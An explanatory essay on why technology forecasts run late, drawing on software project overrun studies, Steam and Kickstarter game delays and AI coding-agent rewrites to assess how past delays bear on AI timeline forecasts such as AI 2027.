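# Why technology forecasts run late, and what delays in self-driving cars and software say about AI timelines

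## What it means for a forecast to run late

A technology forecast predicts when a machine, program or service will exist or reach a stated level of performance. Many well-known forecasts have run late. Large software projects and video games have often come out after the dates their makers gave, and companies have often failed to deliver self-driving cars by the year they promised. People now cite this record in discussions of AI timelines, which are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. They argue that if the builders of ambitious technology are habitually late, advanced AI will probably also arrive later than its forecasters expect.

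Whether that follows depends partly on how late past projects were, why they were late, and what "late" means. A project is late only relative to a date, and people set dates for different purposes.

### Four things called forecasts

Suppose the chief engineer of a company's new payroll system thinks there is a 10 percent chance of finishing it by March, a 50 percent chance by August and a 90 percent chance by the following June. This forecast is a probability distribution over dates. If the system is ready in October, that doesn't by itself show the forecast was wrong, because the engineer gave even odds to a finish after August. Finding fault with forecasts of this kind requires collecting many of them and checking whether about 10 percent of the projects finish by their 10 percent dates.

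The engineer's team also has a plan, a list of tasks with an end date, which people use to coordinate their work. Plans tend to leave out problems that might come up. In *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, the software researcher Jørgensen describes a survey that asked software professionals what they had meant by the estimates they had just given. Of those surveyed, 37 percent meant the effort needed if almost nothing went wrong, 27 percent meant the most likely effort, and only 5 percent meant the figure they were as likely to exceed as not. Overrunning an estimate of the first kind shows only that something went wrong, which the developer never ruled out.

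Management may also have a target, which McConnell defines in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* as a statement of a desirable business objective, such as having a version ready to show at a trade show in May. The date of the trade show doesn't depend on how long the software takes to build. A missed target may mean that the work went badly, or that nobody checked whether the date was feasible.

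A publicly announced date may be meant to win customers, investors or official approval. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, uses the term strategic misrepresentation for deliberately distorting forecasts to get a project funded. His evidence comes mostly from large public works. One consultant recalled asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, and the engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". When a project misses a date announced for such reasons, we learn little about what anyone inside the project believed.

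It is hard to tell honest optimism from salesmanship. Flyvbjerg and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued about this in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, with Kahneman stressing optimism and Flyvbjerg stressing deception. By Flyvbjerg's account, they later agreed that both play a part, and that deception tends to dominate as the money and political pressure grow. A technology company that raises capital by promising a launch date seems to be under high pressure too, though this extrapolates from railways and bridges.

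Mixing up these kinds of forecast can make projects look late when they weren't. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, compared projects within one Norwegian software organisation. Projects used 11 percent more effort than estimated when the estimate was of the most likely effort, and 8 percent less when it included a buffer for risk. Once the researchers removed the buffers, the second group also overran, by about 10 percent. The developers in both groups were about equally good at estimating, but in a survey that recorded only the unadjusted figures, one group would have appeared late and the other early.

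### The lateness ratio

The lateness ratio makes long and short projects comparable. It is the actual time from forecast to completion divided by the predicted time. A ratio of 1 means the project finished on time, 1.5 means it took 50% longer than predicted, and anything below 1 means it finished early.

Say the payroll team announces on 1 January 2020 that the system will be ready on 1 January 2022, which is 24 months away. It goes into use on 1 January 2023, after 36 months. The lateness ratio is 36/24, or 1.5. A project forecast to take ten years that finished one year late would have a ratio of only 1.1.

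How late a project ran depends on which forecast is the baseline. Suppose that on the original due date the team issued a new forecast of 1 November 2022. That forecast allowed 10 months and the remaining work took 12, for a ratio of 1.2. Most projects look nearly punctual when scored only on their last revision, because a team that keeps moving its date will eventually give one it can meet. The first date is usually the more relevant baseline for AI timelines, because they are also forecasts made well before the outcome is in sight.

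Project managers have their own interest in which baseline is used. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003), a book by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues on very large construction projects, measured cost overruns on the Great Belt and Øresund links in Scandinavia from the budget at the time of the decision to build. The links' management objected and wanted to start from a later budget, drawn up after politicians had changed the designs and the project companies had taken charge. The later baseline is reasonable for judging how well the managers did, but the earlier one is more useful to a government that wants to know what to expect when it approves such a project.

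The ratio depends as much on what counts as finished. If the payroll system went live in January 2023 without its tax module, and the module arrived that July, the ratio against the first date is 1.5 counting to January or 1.75 counting to July. One of the researchers on the Norwegian study had worked on a project that was two weeks behind a fixed deadline. The team cut testing to meet it, so an outside survey would have recorded no delay. Overruns can also be overstated. Another project in the study showed a 50 percent overrun in effort, which fell to 10 percent when the researchers adjusted for features added along the way. Abandoned projects have no lateness ratio, so an average over finished projects leaves out some of the worst failures.

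### Median and modal dates

A forecaster who assigns probabilities to a range of dates will often be asked for a single year, and has at least two natural choices. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely date. A project can take several times as long as expected but cannot finish before today, so the distribution is lopsided and the two dates differ.

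A forecaster might give an event a 20 percent chance of happening next year, 18 percent the year after and 14 percent in the third year, with the remaining 48 percent spread thinly over later years. The modal year is next year, and the median falls in the third year, when the running total first passes 50 percent. By the forecaster's own numbers, the event has an 80 percent chance of coming after the modal year.

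An unbiased forecaster's median dates should pass without the event about half the time, so one missed median is weak evidence of bias. Ten independent misses in a row would be strong evidence, because an unbiased forecaster would have such a run only about once in a thousand tries, or (½)¹⁰. If the ten dates were modal years like the one above, the same run would occur about one time in nine.

Independence matters here because ten car companies that all overestimated the same technology in the same year count as closer to one miss than to ten. A one-sided record also doesn't show what caused the errors. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reasoned that if bad data were the main problem, errors in cost forecasts should scatter around zero, but rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average. That is good evidence of bias, but both honest optimism and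 strategic misrepresentation would produce it.

Confusion between modes and medians has already affected public discussion of AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that 2027 was close to the modal year for basically all of the team, and that the lead author's median had moved later by the time the scenario was published. When the group released new numbers, several newspapers reported a delay. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles had compared an old modal year with new medians. The forecasts had slipped, but by less than that comparison suggested.

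A forecast can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If a government slowed the work down and the date passed, that would not show that the forecast was wrong, because its assumption would not have held.

### Inside view, outside view and the planning fallacy

The standard account of why plans run late comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky wrote for the US military's research agency and published as a paper in 1979. It distinguishes information about the case at hand, such as the team, the design and the remaining tasks, from information about how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when those details are scanty, and neglect the record of similar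 cases even when they know it.

People who neglect the record of similar past projects tend to expect their own to go faster than those did. Kahneman and Tversky called this tendency the planning fallacy. They noted that it often occurs even where people are penalized for underestimating, so wishful thinking is not the whole explanation. Buehler et al. (1994), who studied the effect in experiments, stressed that people know their predictions are usually unrealistic but are still optimistic about the next task. The term properly covers forecasts of one's own work. An outsider who predicts too early a date for someone else's invention has also made an error, but it is not obviously the planning fallacy.

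Four other terms come from the same line of research. A reference class is a set of comparable past cases, and a base rate is how often something happened in that set. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the results of those cases, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. Kahneman and Tversky originally called these the "external" and "internal" approaches. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the newer terms.

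In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. According to his *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had been meeting for about a year when he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Fox had known this all along, yet his own estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The book took eight more years, a lateness ratio of about 4 against the team's central guess. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and argues for the outside view on general grounds.

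The outside view need not replace the inside view. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving toward the expert's own guess, by an amount that depends on how well such guesses have predicted outcomes:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (expert's guess − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past guesses and results, 0 if the guesses are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000. With r at 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800.

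Kahneman and Tversky also saw that some projects seem too different to compare, and suggested predicting a different quantity. The costs of a new aircraft and a new drug have little in common, but the percentage by which each exceeds its budget reflects how realistic planners are, which may be similar across fields. The lateness ratio applies the same idea to time, which makes it reasonable to consider payroll systems and AI together at all. Still, they thought many problems were "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record to consult, and gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as one example. Forecasting advanced AI is at least as much like forecasting that cure as it is like forecasting when a textbook will be finished.

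### Capability, deployment and diffusion

A date for a technology can refer to any of three stages. Capability is what a system can do in a test or demonstration. Deployment is regular use by customers. Diffusion is the later spread of that use through the economy.

The gaps between a technology's development, its adoption and its economic effects can be long. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to change their layouts to benefit. They cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also contrast AlphaZero,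 a program that learned board games by playing itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which needed over two decades of similar practice and improvement because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

A forecast of capability can come true on time while a forecast of deployment for the same technology is years late. Most AI timelines are about capability, though the distinction is not always sharp. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. This describes what the systems could do, so the forecast can come true without any layoffs. The records of late projects, by contrast, are mostly about delivering finished products to customers.

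### The argument from past delays

With these terms in place, the argument that AI will come later than predicted has three steps.

1. *Ambitious technology projects usually finish later than predicted.* The delay records of software projects, video games and self-driving cars test this, as do scored collections of technology forecasts in general, many of them by people with no project of their own to plan.
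2. *Advanced AI is such a project.* Evidence about causes is what matters here: experiments on how people estimate their own tasks, the arithmetic of schedules, and the history of what held up self-driving cars after their early demonstrations. A delay that came from proving a car safe in traffic might recur when a hospital adopts AI, but it gives little reason to expect a slower rise in test scores.
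3. *Therefore predicted dates for AI should be moved back.* Scored forecasts of AI progress bear on this most directly, since they show whether people who predict AI have in fact erred on the early side or the late side.

People disagree a good deal about which past cases belong in the reference class for AI. But anyone who uses past delays to push back an AI forecast also needs to know what kind of date it gives and whether the forecaster has already pushed it back. When *AI 2027* came out, the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for an AI that outperforms human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he had pushed the model's date back to allow for things it might have missed. Pushing his 2030 date back again to account for past delays would repeat at least some of that correction.

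## How late large software projects finish

Most audits and surveys of completed software projects put the average schedule overrun between about 20 and 55 percent, a lateness ratio of 1.2 to 1.55. The much larger figures people quote, overruns of 200 percent or more, mostly describe cost, which the biggest studies have concentrated on. A project can cost three times its budget without taking three times as long as planned.

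### Cost overruns

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the budgets and final costs of 1,471 IT projects, which cost $167 million on average. The average cost overrun was 27 percent. But one in six projects went over budget by an average of 200 percent and took almost 70 percent longer than scheduled. Flyvbjerg and Budzier call these projects Black Swans, Nassim Taleb's term for rare, high-impact events that seem predictable only in hindsight.

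*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. Most were small, with a median estimate of $0.7 million, and the whole sample cost less than a quarter as much as the earlier 1,471 projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate because a few overruns were enormous. The worst was a workflow job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, which alone adds about six percentage points to the sample's average overrun.

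*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, compares IT with 22 other types of project. According to a summary by Aaron Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, only 41 percent of its 5,360 IT projects went over budget, one of the better records among the project types. But the 18 percent that went more than half over budget overran by 453 percent on average, enough to add about 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, which draws on a slightly different version of the same database, gives an average overrun of 73 percent for IT. On these figures, the other four-fifths of IT projects, taken together, came in a little under budget. By contrast, nearly all nuclear power plants exceed their budgets, by 120 percent on average.

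### What an infinite mean implies for a planner

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues describe the extreme overruns with a power law, a distribution in which large values get rarer at a fixed rate. Let X be actual cost divided by estimated cost, and x₀ the point where the tail begins. The share of projects in the tail that reach at least x is then

P(X ≥ x) = (x₀ / x)^α

Each doubling of x divides the share by 2^α. With an α of 1.3, about 40 percent of the projects whose cost reaches twice the estimate also reach four times the estimate, and about 40 percent of those reach eight times. Under a bell curve, the share would shrink faster with each doubling, and overruns of that size would practically never happen.

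Whether such a distribution has a finite mean depends on α. Sort the projects into bands: two to four times the estimate, four to eight times, and so on. Costs in each band are about twice as large as in the band before, relative to the estimates, but the projects are 2^α times rarer. If α is above 1, each band adds less to the average than the one before, and the total settles down. If α is 1 or less, each band adds at least as much, and the total grows without limit. (The variance has a similar threshold at 2.)

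When the distribution of overruns has an infinite mean, the average of past overruns is not stable, even though each overrun is finite. The average tends to rise as more projects are recorded, because sooner or later one has an overrun far larger than the rest. A reserve based on the average of twenty past projects will therefore probably be too small. Percentiles are more stable, since a single extreme project barely changes them. Planners can also limit the damage in advance by splitting the work into small stages or agreeing when to stop. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest that a company ask whether it would survive if its largest technology project went 400 percent over budget and delivered a quarter to a half of the benefits.

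It is less clear that the mean is infinite. Percival reports an α of 0.92 for IT in the 2025 comparison, the only project type at or below 1. The 2022 paper reports 2.3, but its formula uses an exponent that is one higher for the same tail, so the comparable figure is 1.3, which gives a finite mean. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), an earlier analysis of the 1,471 projects, reports 2.1 from a rough fit by hand. These estimates differ considerably, even though the groups of researchers overlap. In the 2022 data, the mean becomes infinite only if the tail starts somewhere between 7 and 19 times the estimate, where roughly a hundred projects or fewer remain. The practical advice holds either way, because even with an α of 1.3, a sample ten times as large should have a worst overrun about six times as large.

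In the 2022 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues also propose that the cause is trouble in one component spreading to others that depend on it. They simulated systems of 300 components, gave one component in each system an overrun of random size, and passed it along the connections. Across 5,000 runs, the largest overruns followed a power law. The simulation is fairly weak support for the proposed cause, because they built in one component with 75 connections and another with 25, and the power law fitted only projects that cost more than about 29 times their estimate. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism on real projects.

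### Schedule overruns

*Double Whammy* reports an average schedule overrun of 55 percent across all 1,471 projects, 60 percent for those over budget, and 68 percent for the Black Swans. The better-known 2011 article leaves out the average for the whole sample. The "almost 70 percent" that people quote for the Black Swans is only slightly worse than that average, although their cost overruns were about seven times the average.

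*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 public-sector projects, probably mostly the same ones. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24 percent longer than expected, while the typical cost outlier took 41 percent longer. These are medians, which is partly why they are lower than the averages above. They also exclude about half of the projects, whose budgets were cut by an average of 75 percent and for which the paper gives no schedule figure.

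Measured by schedule overrun, software is about as late as other big projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* lists overruns of 37 percent for IT, 45 percent for rail, 44 percent for dams, 38 percent for roads and for energy, and 23 percent for bridges and tunnels. The Olympics have no overrun because the date of the opening ceremony is fixed. Jørgensen's slides, *How to identify risky IT projects*, include the same figure for IT in a comparison credited to Flyvbjerg and Budzier. The average length of IT projects is 3.3 years, so the delay is about 11 months if that is the actual length, or 15 months if it is the planned length.

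The 37 percent figure has a weaker basis than its reappearance in *Regression to the Tail* (2020) might suggest. The 2016 study cites no source for its schedule figures. It cites a 2011 paper by Budzier and Flyvbjerg for its 107 percent IT cost overrun, but their published analyses of the 1,471 projects put the overrun at 27 percent. Still, 37 percent is at least plausible, because it lies between the median of 24 percent and the mean of 55 percent.

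Other researchers have mostly found shorter delays. Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002 and found schedule overruns of about 22 percent. By contrast, Little (2006) followed 106 projects at a single software company and found that they took twice as long as estimated on average, and nearly seven times as long in the worst case.

| Source | Projects | Schedule overrun | Lateness ratio |
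|---|---|---|---|
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg, *Double Whammy* | 1,471, mostly US public agencies | 55% (mean) | 1.55 |
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg, *Overspend?* | 1,355, public sector | 24% (median) | 1.24 |
| *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* | IT projects, number not given | 37% | 1.37 |
| Moløkken and Jørgensen | ten surveys, 1984–2002 | 22% | 1.22 |
| Little | 106, one company | about 100% (mean) | 2.0 |

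Lateness also has a fat tail, though a thinner one than cost. The 2022 paper fitted a power law to the schedules of 962 projects, with a tail that begins at 1.08 times the planned time and an α of 2.3 in the terms used here, so both the mean and the variance are finite. By that fit, about a quarter of the projects that run at least 8 percent late take more than twice as long as planned, and about a tenth take more than three times as long. Of the projects that reach double their planned time, 2 or 3 percent go on to reach ten times, compared with about 12 percent for cost. Planners can therefore trust an average lateness ratio more than an average cost overrun, though even with this thinner tail, a project's expected remaining time can grow as it slips.

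### Who supplied the projects

The sample of 1,471 projects is less representative than its size suggests. Budzier and Flyvbjerg asked about 200 private organisations for data, and the 20 that took part contributed 142 projects. Another 149 came from reports by British and American government auditors, who have good reason to pick projects already in trouble. The other 1,180 came from budget forms that US federal agencies file with the White House. The researchers counted these as finished once they had spent at least 90 percent of their budget. A project can spend that much with a lot of work still to do, so this rule probably makes some projects look less late than they were.

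For the 2022 paper, the team approached 367 firms, and 29 agreed to share data. Some were suppliers that shared records of their clients' projects. The team accepted only organisations that formally tracked estimates and results, and the sample excludes projects that their owners terminated. The team argues that firms with good records and a willingness to share them are likely to manage projects better than average, so projects in general probably do worse than those in the sample. That seems right, though the size of the difference is hard to estimate.

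Leaving out cancelled projects affects estimates of lateness more than estimates of cost. In May 1996 a British government agency and the Post Office ordered a computer system for paying welfare benefits. The system was due by January 1999, but they abandoned it in May 1999, when the latest forecast was that it would be three years late. Jørgensen estimates in his slides that 10 to 20 percent of all IT projects are never completed, or bring the client little or no benefit.

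### The CHAOS figures

For many years the most widely quoted numbers on late software came from the CHAOS reports of the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its first survey, in 1994, gave average overruns of 189 percent for cost and 222 percent for schedule. If the schedule figure were right, a typical lateness ratio would be above 3, and the case for pushing back any technology forecast would be much stronger.

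Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) challenged Standish's average cost overrun of 189 percent, which is more than five times the average of about a third that they had found in other surveys. Critics have objected that Standish's sample leaned toward failures and that nobody outside the firm could check how it had collected the data. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, Standish also averaged only the projects that overran, leaving out every project that met its budget. In their own sample, the same restriction raises the average cost overrun from 27 to 70 percent.

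Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*, criticised Standish's categories. Standish calls a project successful only if it finishes on time and on budget with all its planned features. A manager who pads every estimate will do well by that standard, while one who gives honest even-odds estimates will fail about half the time. Average overruns can also mislead. At one organisation that Eveleens and Verhoef studied, 867 projects ran 286 percent over budget on average, but the median project came in 38 percent under budget.

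Standish's figures are still cited. *The Impact of IT Projects Complexity on Cost Overruns and Schedule Delays* (2022) repeats a finding from 2004 that 71 percent of American IT projects were over budget and late. That year Standish classed 53 percent of projects as challenged and 18 percent as failed. The 71 percent seems to be the sum of these two figures. If so, it is the share of projects that fell short in any way, including those that were abandoned.

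The critics' lower numbers also have problems. Many come from surveys of project managers, who were describing their own work and, as Budzier and Flyvbjerg point out, may have resented the reputation Standish had given them. Chief financial officers surveyed in 2010 reported that only 7 percent of projects had been on time and 68 percent had suffered major delays.

### Reference class forecasting

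Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg developed it for large public works, and in 2004 the UK government decided to use it in appraising large transport projects. In outline it works like this:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find out by how much each project in the class overran, and sort the overruns from smallest to largest.
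3. Decide what risk of overrunning is acceptable and read off the matching percentile. Anyone willing to accept a 20 percent risk takes the overrun that 80 percent of past projects stayed within, and adds it to the estimate. The addition is called an uplift.

In an example from Jørgensen's slides, a team expects a job to take 1,000 hours. Among similar past projects, 90 percent overran by 60 percent or less. The team would therefore need to budget 1,600 hours to keep the risk of an overrun to 10 percent.

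The same method works for dates, as long as the class includes projects that never finished. Suppose the payroll team from the previous section, with its 24-month plan, finds twenty comparable projects. Three were abandoned, and the other seventeen had these lateness ratios:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.6, 4.0

Half of the twenty projects finished with a ratio of 1.3 or less, so the team has an even chance of finishing within 31 months. To set a date with only a 20 percent risk of overrun, the team uses the ratio of the sixteenth project, 2.6, which gives 62 months. If it had forgotten the three abandoned projects, it would have used the fourteenth of the remaining seventeen and promised the system in 43 months.

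How much to add to a budget depends heavily on the type of project. In *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, 59 percent of IT projects met their budgets and 18 percent exceeded them by more than half. On those figures, a $10 million IT project with nothing added to its budget would have a 41 percent risk of overrunning, and raising the budget to $15 million would cut the risk to 18 percent. A city preparing to host the Olympics would have to add 118 percent to its budget to have even odds of staying within it, and 273 percent to cut the risk of overrunning to 20 percent.

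People running a project often see it as unique and say that no class of past projects fits it. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) treats this habit as a bias that may itself harm performance. In the public-sector sample, projects whose staff called them unique were three times as likely to become Black Swans. But the staff may have been right that their projects were unusual, and Jørgensen lists being substantially different from earlier work among the signs of a risky project.

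Even size is a debatable basis for choosing a reference class. In the public-sector study, each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost overrun. But in the 2022 paper, cost overruns did not differ significantly between short and long projects, and neither did the tails of the overrun distributions for small and large projects.

The evidence that reference class forecasting improves accuracy is weaker than its official adoption suggests. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Students who first had to recall their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings 20 percent lower. They were less overconfident, but the task has little to do with scheduling a project. He also notes that none of the several hundred transport forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed was a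 reference class forecast, so the overruns they recorded can't be used to judge the method. In software, Jørgensen (2004) reviewed 15 studies that compared expert estimates with formal models and found no clear winner. The models weren't reference class forecasts, but the result is a reason to doubt that statistics from past projects always beat expert judgment.

The best argument for the method is that an 80th-percentile uplift would, by construction, have covered 80 percent of past cases, and will cover the same share of future cases if they resemble the past ones.

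### Low estimates given on purpose

Reference class forecasting corrects for bias whatever its source. But the source matters when we apply the record of late projects to other people's forecasts, because a forecaster with nothing to sell has no motive for strategic misrepresentation.

Flyvbjerg doubts that poor data and models explain low estimates, because professionals would have corrected those over time, yet cost forecasts for transport projects did not improve in 70 years. He distinguishes deliberate underestimates from honest optimism mainly by how much political pressure the planners were under.

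This is a reasonable guide, but it doesn't settle individual cases. Projects under heavy pressure also tend to have passionate supporters, who may sincerely believe their own low numbers. The clearest evidence of deception would be a private estimate higher than the published one. *Double Whammy* instead looks for politics in the shape of the cost distribution, and treats the 6 percent of projects that came in more than 30 percent under budget as the result of budget cuts. That may be correct, but a cost distribution can't show what anyone intended.

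Deliberately low budgets also seem a poor explanation for the typical IT project, because about half of IT projects stay within budget, compared with one in ten rail projects.

Low estimates can also win without anyone lying or being especially optimistic. If ten honest bidders make random errors and the client picks the cheapest, the winner will probably be someone who guessed too low, an effect known as the winner's curse. Jørgensen tested this by having 20 developers estimate and then complete the same five tasks. The lower the estimate a client would have selected, the more likely the work was to overrun it.

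### AI coding agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from before AI coding agents, programs that can write and test software with little supervision. In 2026 engineers used them to rewrite some very large programs quickly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, and that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, said the AI cost about $120,000 and guessed that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

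These cases are good evidence that some software work has become much faster, but they provide little evidence about lateness, which is measured against a date given in advance. If agents let a team finish a project in a fifth of the time, and its managers also promise it in a fifth of the time, the lateness ratio stays the same.

Rewrites also have unusual advantages. The old program already defines what the new one has to do, and engineers can test the new one against it. The troubled projects in the audits often had to satisfy other organisations too. When Levi Strauss replaced its computer systems, for instance, Walmart insisted that the new ones connect to Walmart's supply chain software.

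People tend to publish the rewrites that worked. A team that gave up after a month has much less reason to write about it, so two published successes are compatible with a success rate of 90 percent or of 10 percent. In their 2011 article, Flyvbjerg and Budzier also described a success, which they presented as a spectacular exception. A bank in Dubai finished a new core system only 7 percent late even though a merger had doubled the size of the project. To get a base rate for AI-assisted projects, someone would have to list the projects when they start, record the promised dates, and count the abandoned ones too.

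## How late video games are released

Video games come closer than most software to providing such a list. Publishers announce release dates publicly, thousands of games come out every year, and anyone can check whether a game went on sale on the announced date. Researchers had to persuade companies to share private records of the IT projects, but they don't have to for games. But a release date is partly a marketing decision, so a late release doesn't always mean the work was late.

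### Release dates on Steam

In *An Empirical Study of Delayed Games on Steam*, Grewal, Lin and colleagues (2022) examined 23,485 games on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. Developers can post a release date on a game's store page before launch, and an independent website, SteamDB, logs every change to it. The researchers used logs from January 2016 to April 2020 to compare the first date posted with the day the game came out. They excluded games that never came out. They also excluded games that came out early, because many of those had started with an unrealistic date, such as one far in the future.

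About 4,000 of the games at first had only a vague release date, such as "2019" or "soon". Of the 19,421 with a specific release day, 48 percent came out late. The median delay among the late games was 14 days, and their release dates typically changed once. About one in six late games was delayed by more than three months. The 48 percent figure leaves out games that came out early, which would lower it, and games that never came out, which would raise it.

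A few of these delays came from developers who kept pushing back the date so that their game would stay on Steam's list of upcoming releases, where players might notice it. Developers could change a date whenever they liked until August 2019, when Steam's owner, Valve, started requiring approval. The sample has 149 games whose dates changed at least ten times, all from before that rule. They make up less than 1 percent of the total, so they hardly affect the median.

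The share of late games rose from 28 percent in 2016 to 53–55 percent from 2018 on. Grewal and colleagues conclude that delays have become more common, but part of the rise may be because they included only games whose first posted date was on record. If the records begin in January 2016, any game in the sample released that spring had its date posted at most a few months ahead. Games with dates posted further ahead, which had more time to slip, could only enter the sample later.

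The share of games released late varied little by genre, from 48 percent for action and adventure games to 52 percent for simulations. By the study's counts, 49 percent of games by independent developers were late, compared with 45 percent of the rest. The gap was wider for "early access" games, which go on sale unfinished. Of these, 56 percent were late, compared with 46 percent of other games. Early access games have two release dates, one for the early version and one for the final version. The researchers allowed for this, but perhaps not completely.

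Announcing a range instead of a day helped in some cases:

| First date posted | Released within it | Median time from posting to start of range |
|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 52% | not reported |
| Month and year | 69% | 7 days |
| Quarter and year | 44% | 39 days |
| Year only | 67% | 0 days |

Games whose developers named a quarter did worse than any other group, even though a quarter should be easier to hit than a month. Those developers also posted their dates furthest ahead. The median game in this group came out 139 days after its developer posted the quarter, which is about 10 days after a typical quarter would have ended. Grewal and colleagues suggest that developers name a quarter when they aren't yet sure of the date. The result for games given only a year is less impressive than it looks, because the year had typically already begun when the developer posted it.

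### Estimates on Kickstarter

On Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, people pay in advance for things that don't exist yet. Each campaign page gives an estimated delivery date, and at least one studio found that it could no longer change its date when it realised how much the work had grown. Kickstarter is therefore a good source of first forecasts, which companies elsewhere often revise or never publish.

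Cliqist, a games website, looked at the 371 games funded on Kickstarter between 2009 and 2015 that eventually came out. Of these, 86 (23 percent) came out on or before their estimated date. The other 285 were late, some by a month and others by two or three years.

Academic research on crowdfunding gives a similar figure. *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2013) found that over 75 percent of projects delivered their products later than expected, and that the amount of money raised predicted how late they were. A follow-up, *After the Campaign* (Mollick and Kuppuswamy, 2014), surveyed the creators of larger technology, design and video game projects, most of whom had also delivered late. Delays were longer for projects with bigger goals and for those that raised far more than they had asked for, and shorter for those with a complete schedule drawn up before the campaign. Creators of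 only 158 of the 596 funded projects gave complete answers, although these projects resembled the rest in their goals and funding.

The most popular Kickstarter campaigns had the worst record of releasing games on time. *Why The Majority of Kickstarter Games Fail To Ship On Time* (Okeefe, 2019) covers the 50 games with the most backers. Of the 47 whose firm release dates had passed by then, 44 had missed them. The 35 games that had come out were 13 months late on average.

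One survey seems to contradict this. For *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, Mollick surveyed 47,188 backers of projects of every kind, and 65 percent agreed that their reward had come on time, according to mxdwn Games. But the survey recorded backers' impressions, and someone whose board game arrives three weeks late may well call that on time. It also covered films, food and fashion, which may be easier to deliver than a video game.

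### Why the two records differ

The typical late game on Steam missed its date by two weeks, while the best-known late Kickstarter games missed theirs by more than a year. The developers set those dates at different stages of development. In EGM's *Save the (Release) Date*, the publisher Fellow Traveller explains that it works with loose release windows during development and sets an exact date only about a month before release, when only bug fixes and polish remain. A developer on Kickstarter usually gives a date before doing most of the work, and sometimes before knowing how to do it.

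Matt White, who had almost no programming experience, told his backers that his game *Ghost Song* could be out by May 2014. The game was still unfinished when Okeefe spoke to him in 2019. A colleague called the date an unreasonable guess that had seemed plausible only because similar campaigns were giving similar dates. White was relying on the dates other developers had promised, which looks a bit like taking the outside view, but he needed to know when they had delivered.

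The two-week and 13-month delays differ less when measured against the time the developers had allowed. If a studio announces a release date 30 days ahead and misses it by 14 days, the Steam median, its lateness ratio is 44/30, or about 1.5. According to Cliqist, few Kickstarter developers estimate a release more than two years ahead. A 13-month delay gives a ratio of 37/24, also about 1.5, on a 24-month estimate and 25/12, or about 2.1, on a 12-month estimate.

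These calculations are only illustrations, because neither Grewal nor Okeefe reports how far ahead developers set the dates they missed. Half of the Steam games with release dates also weren't late. Still, the calculations suggest that late games may slip by roughly similar proportions over short and long periods, while the share that arrive on time falls from about half to a quarter or less. AI timelines usually extend years ahead, so the Kickstarter record is the better comparison.

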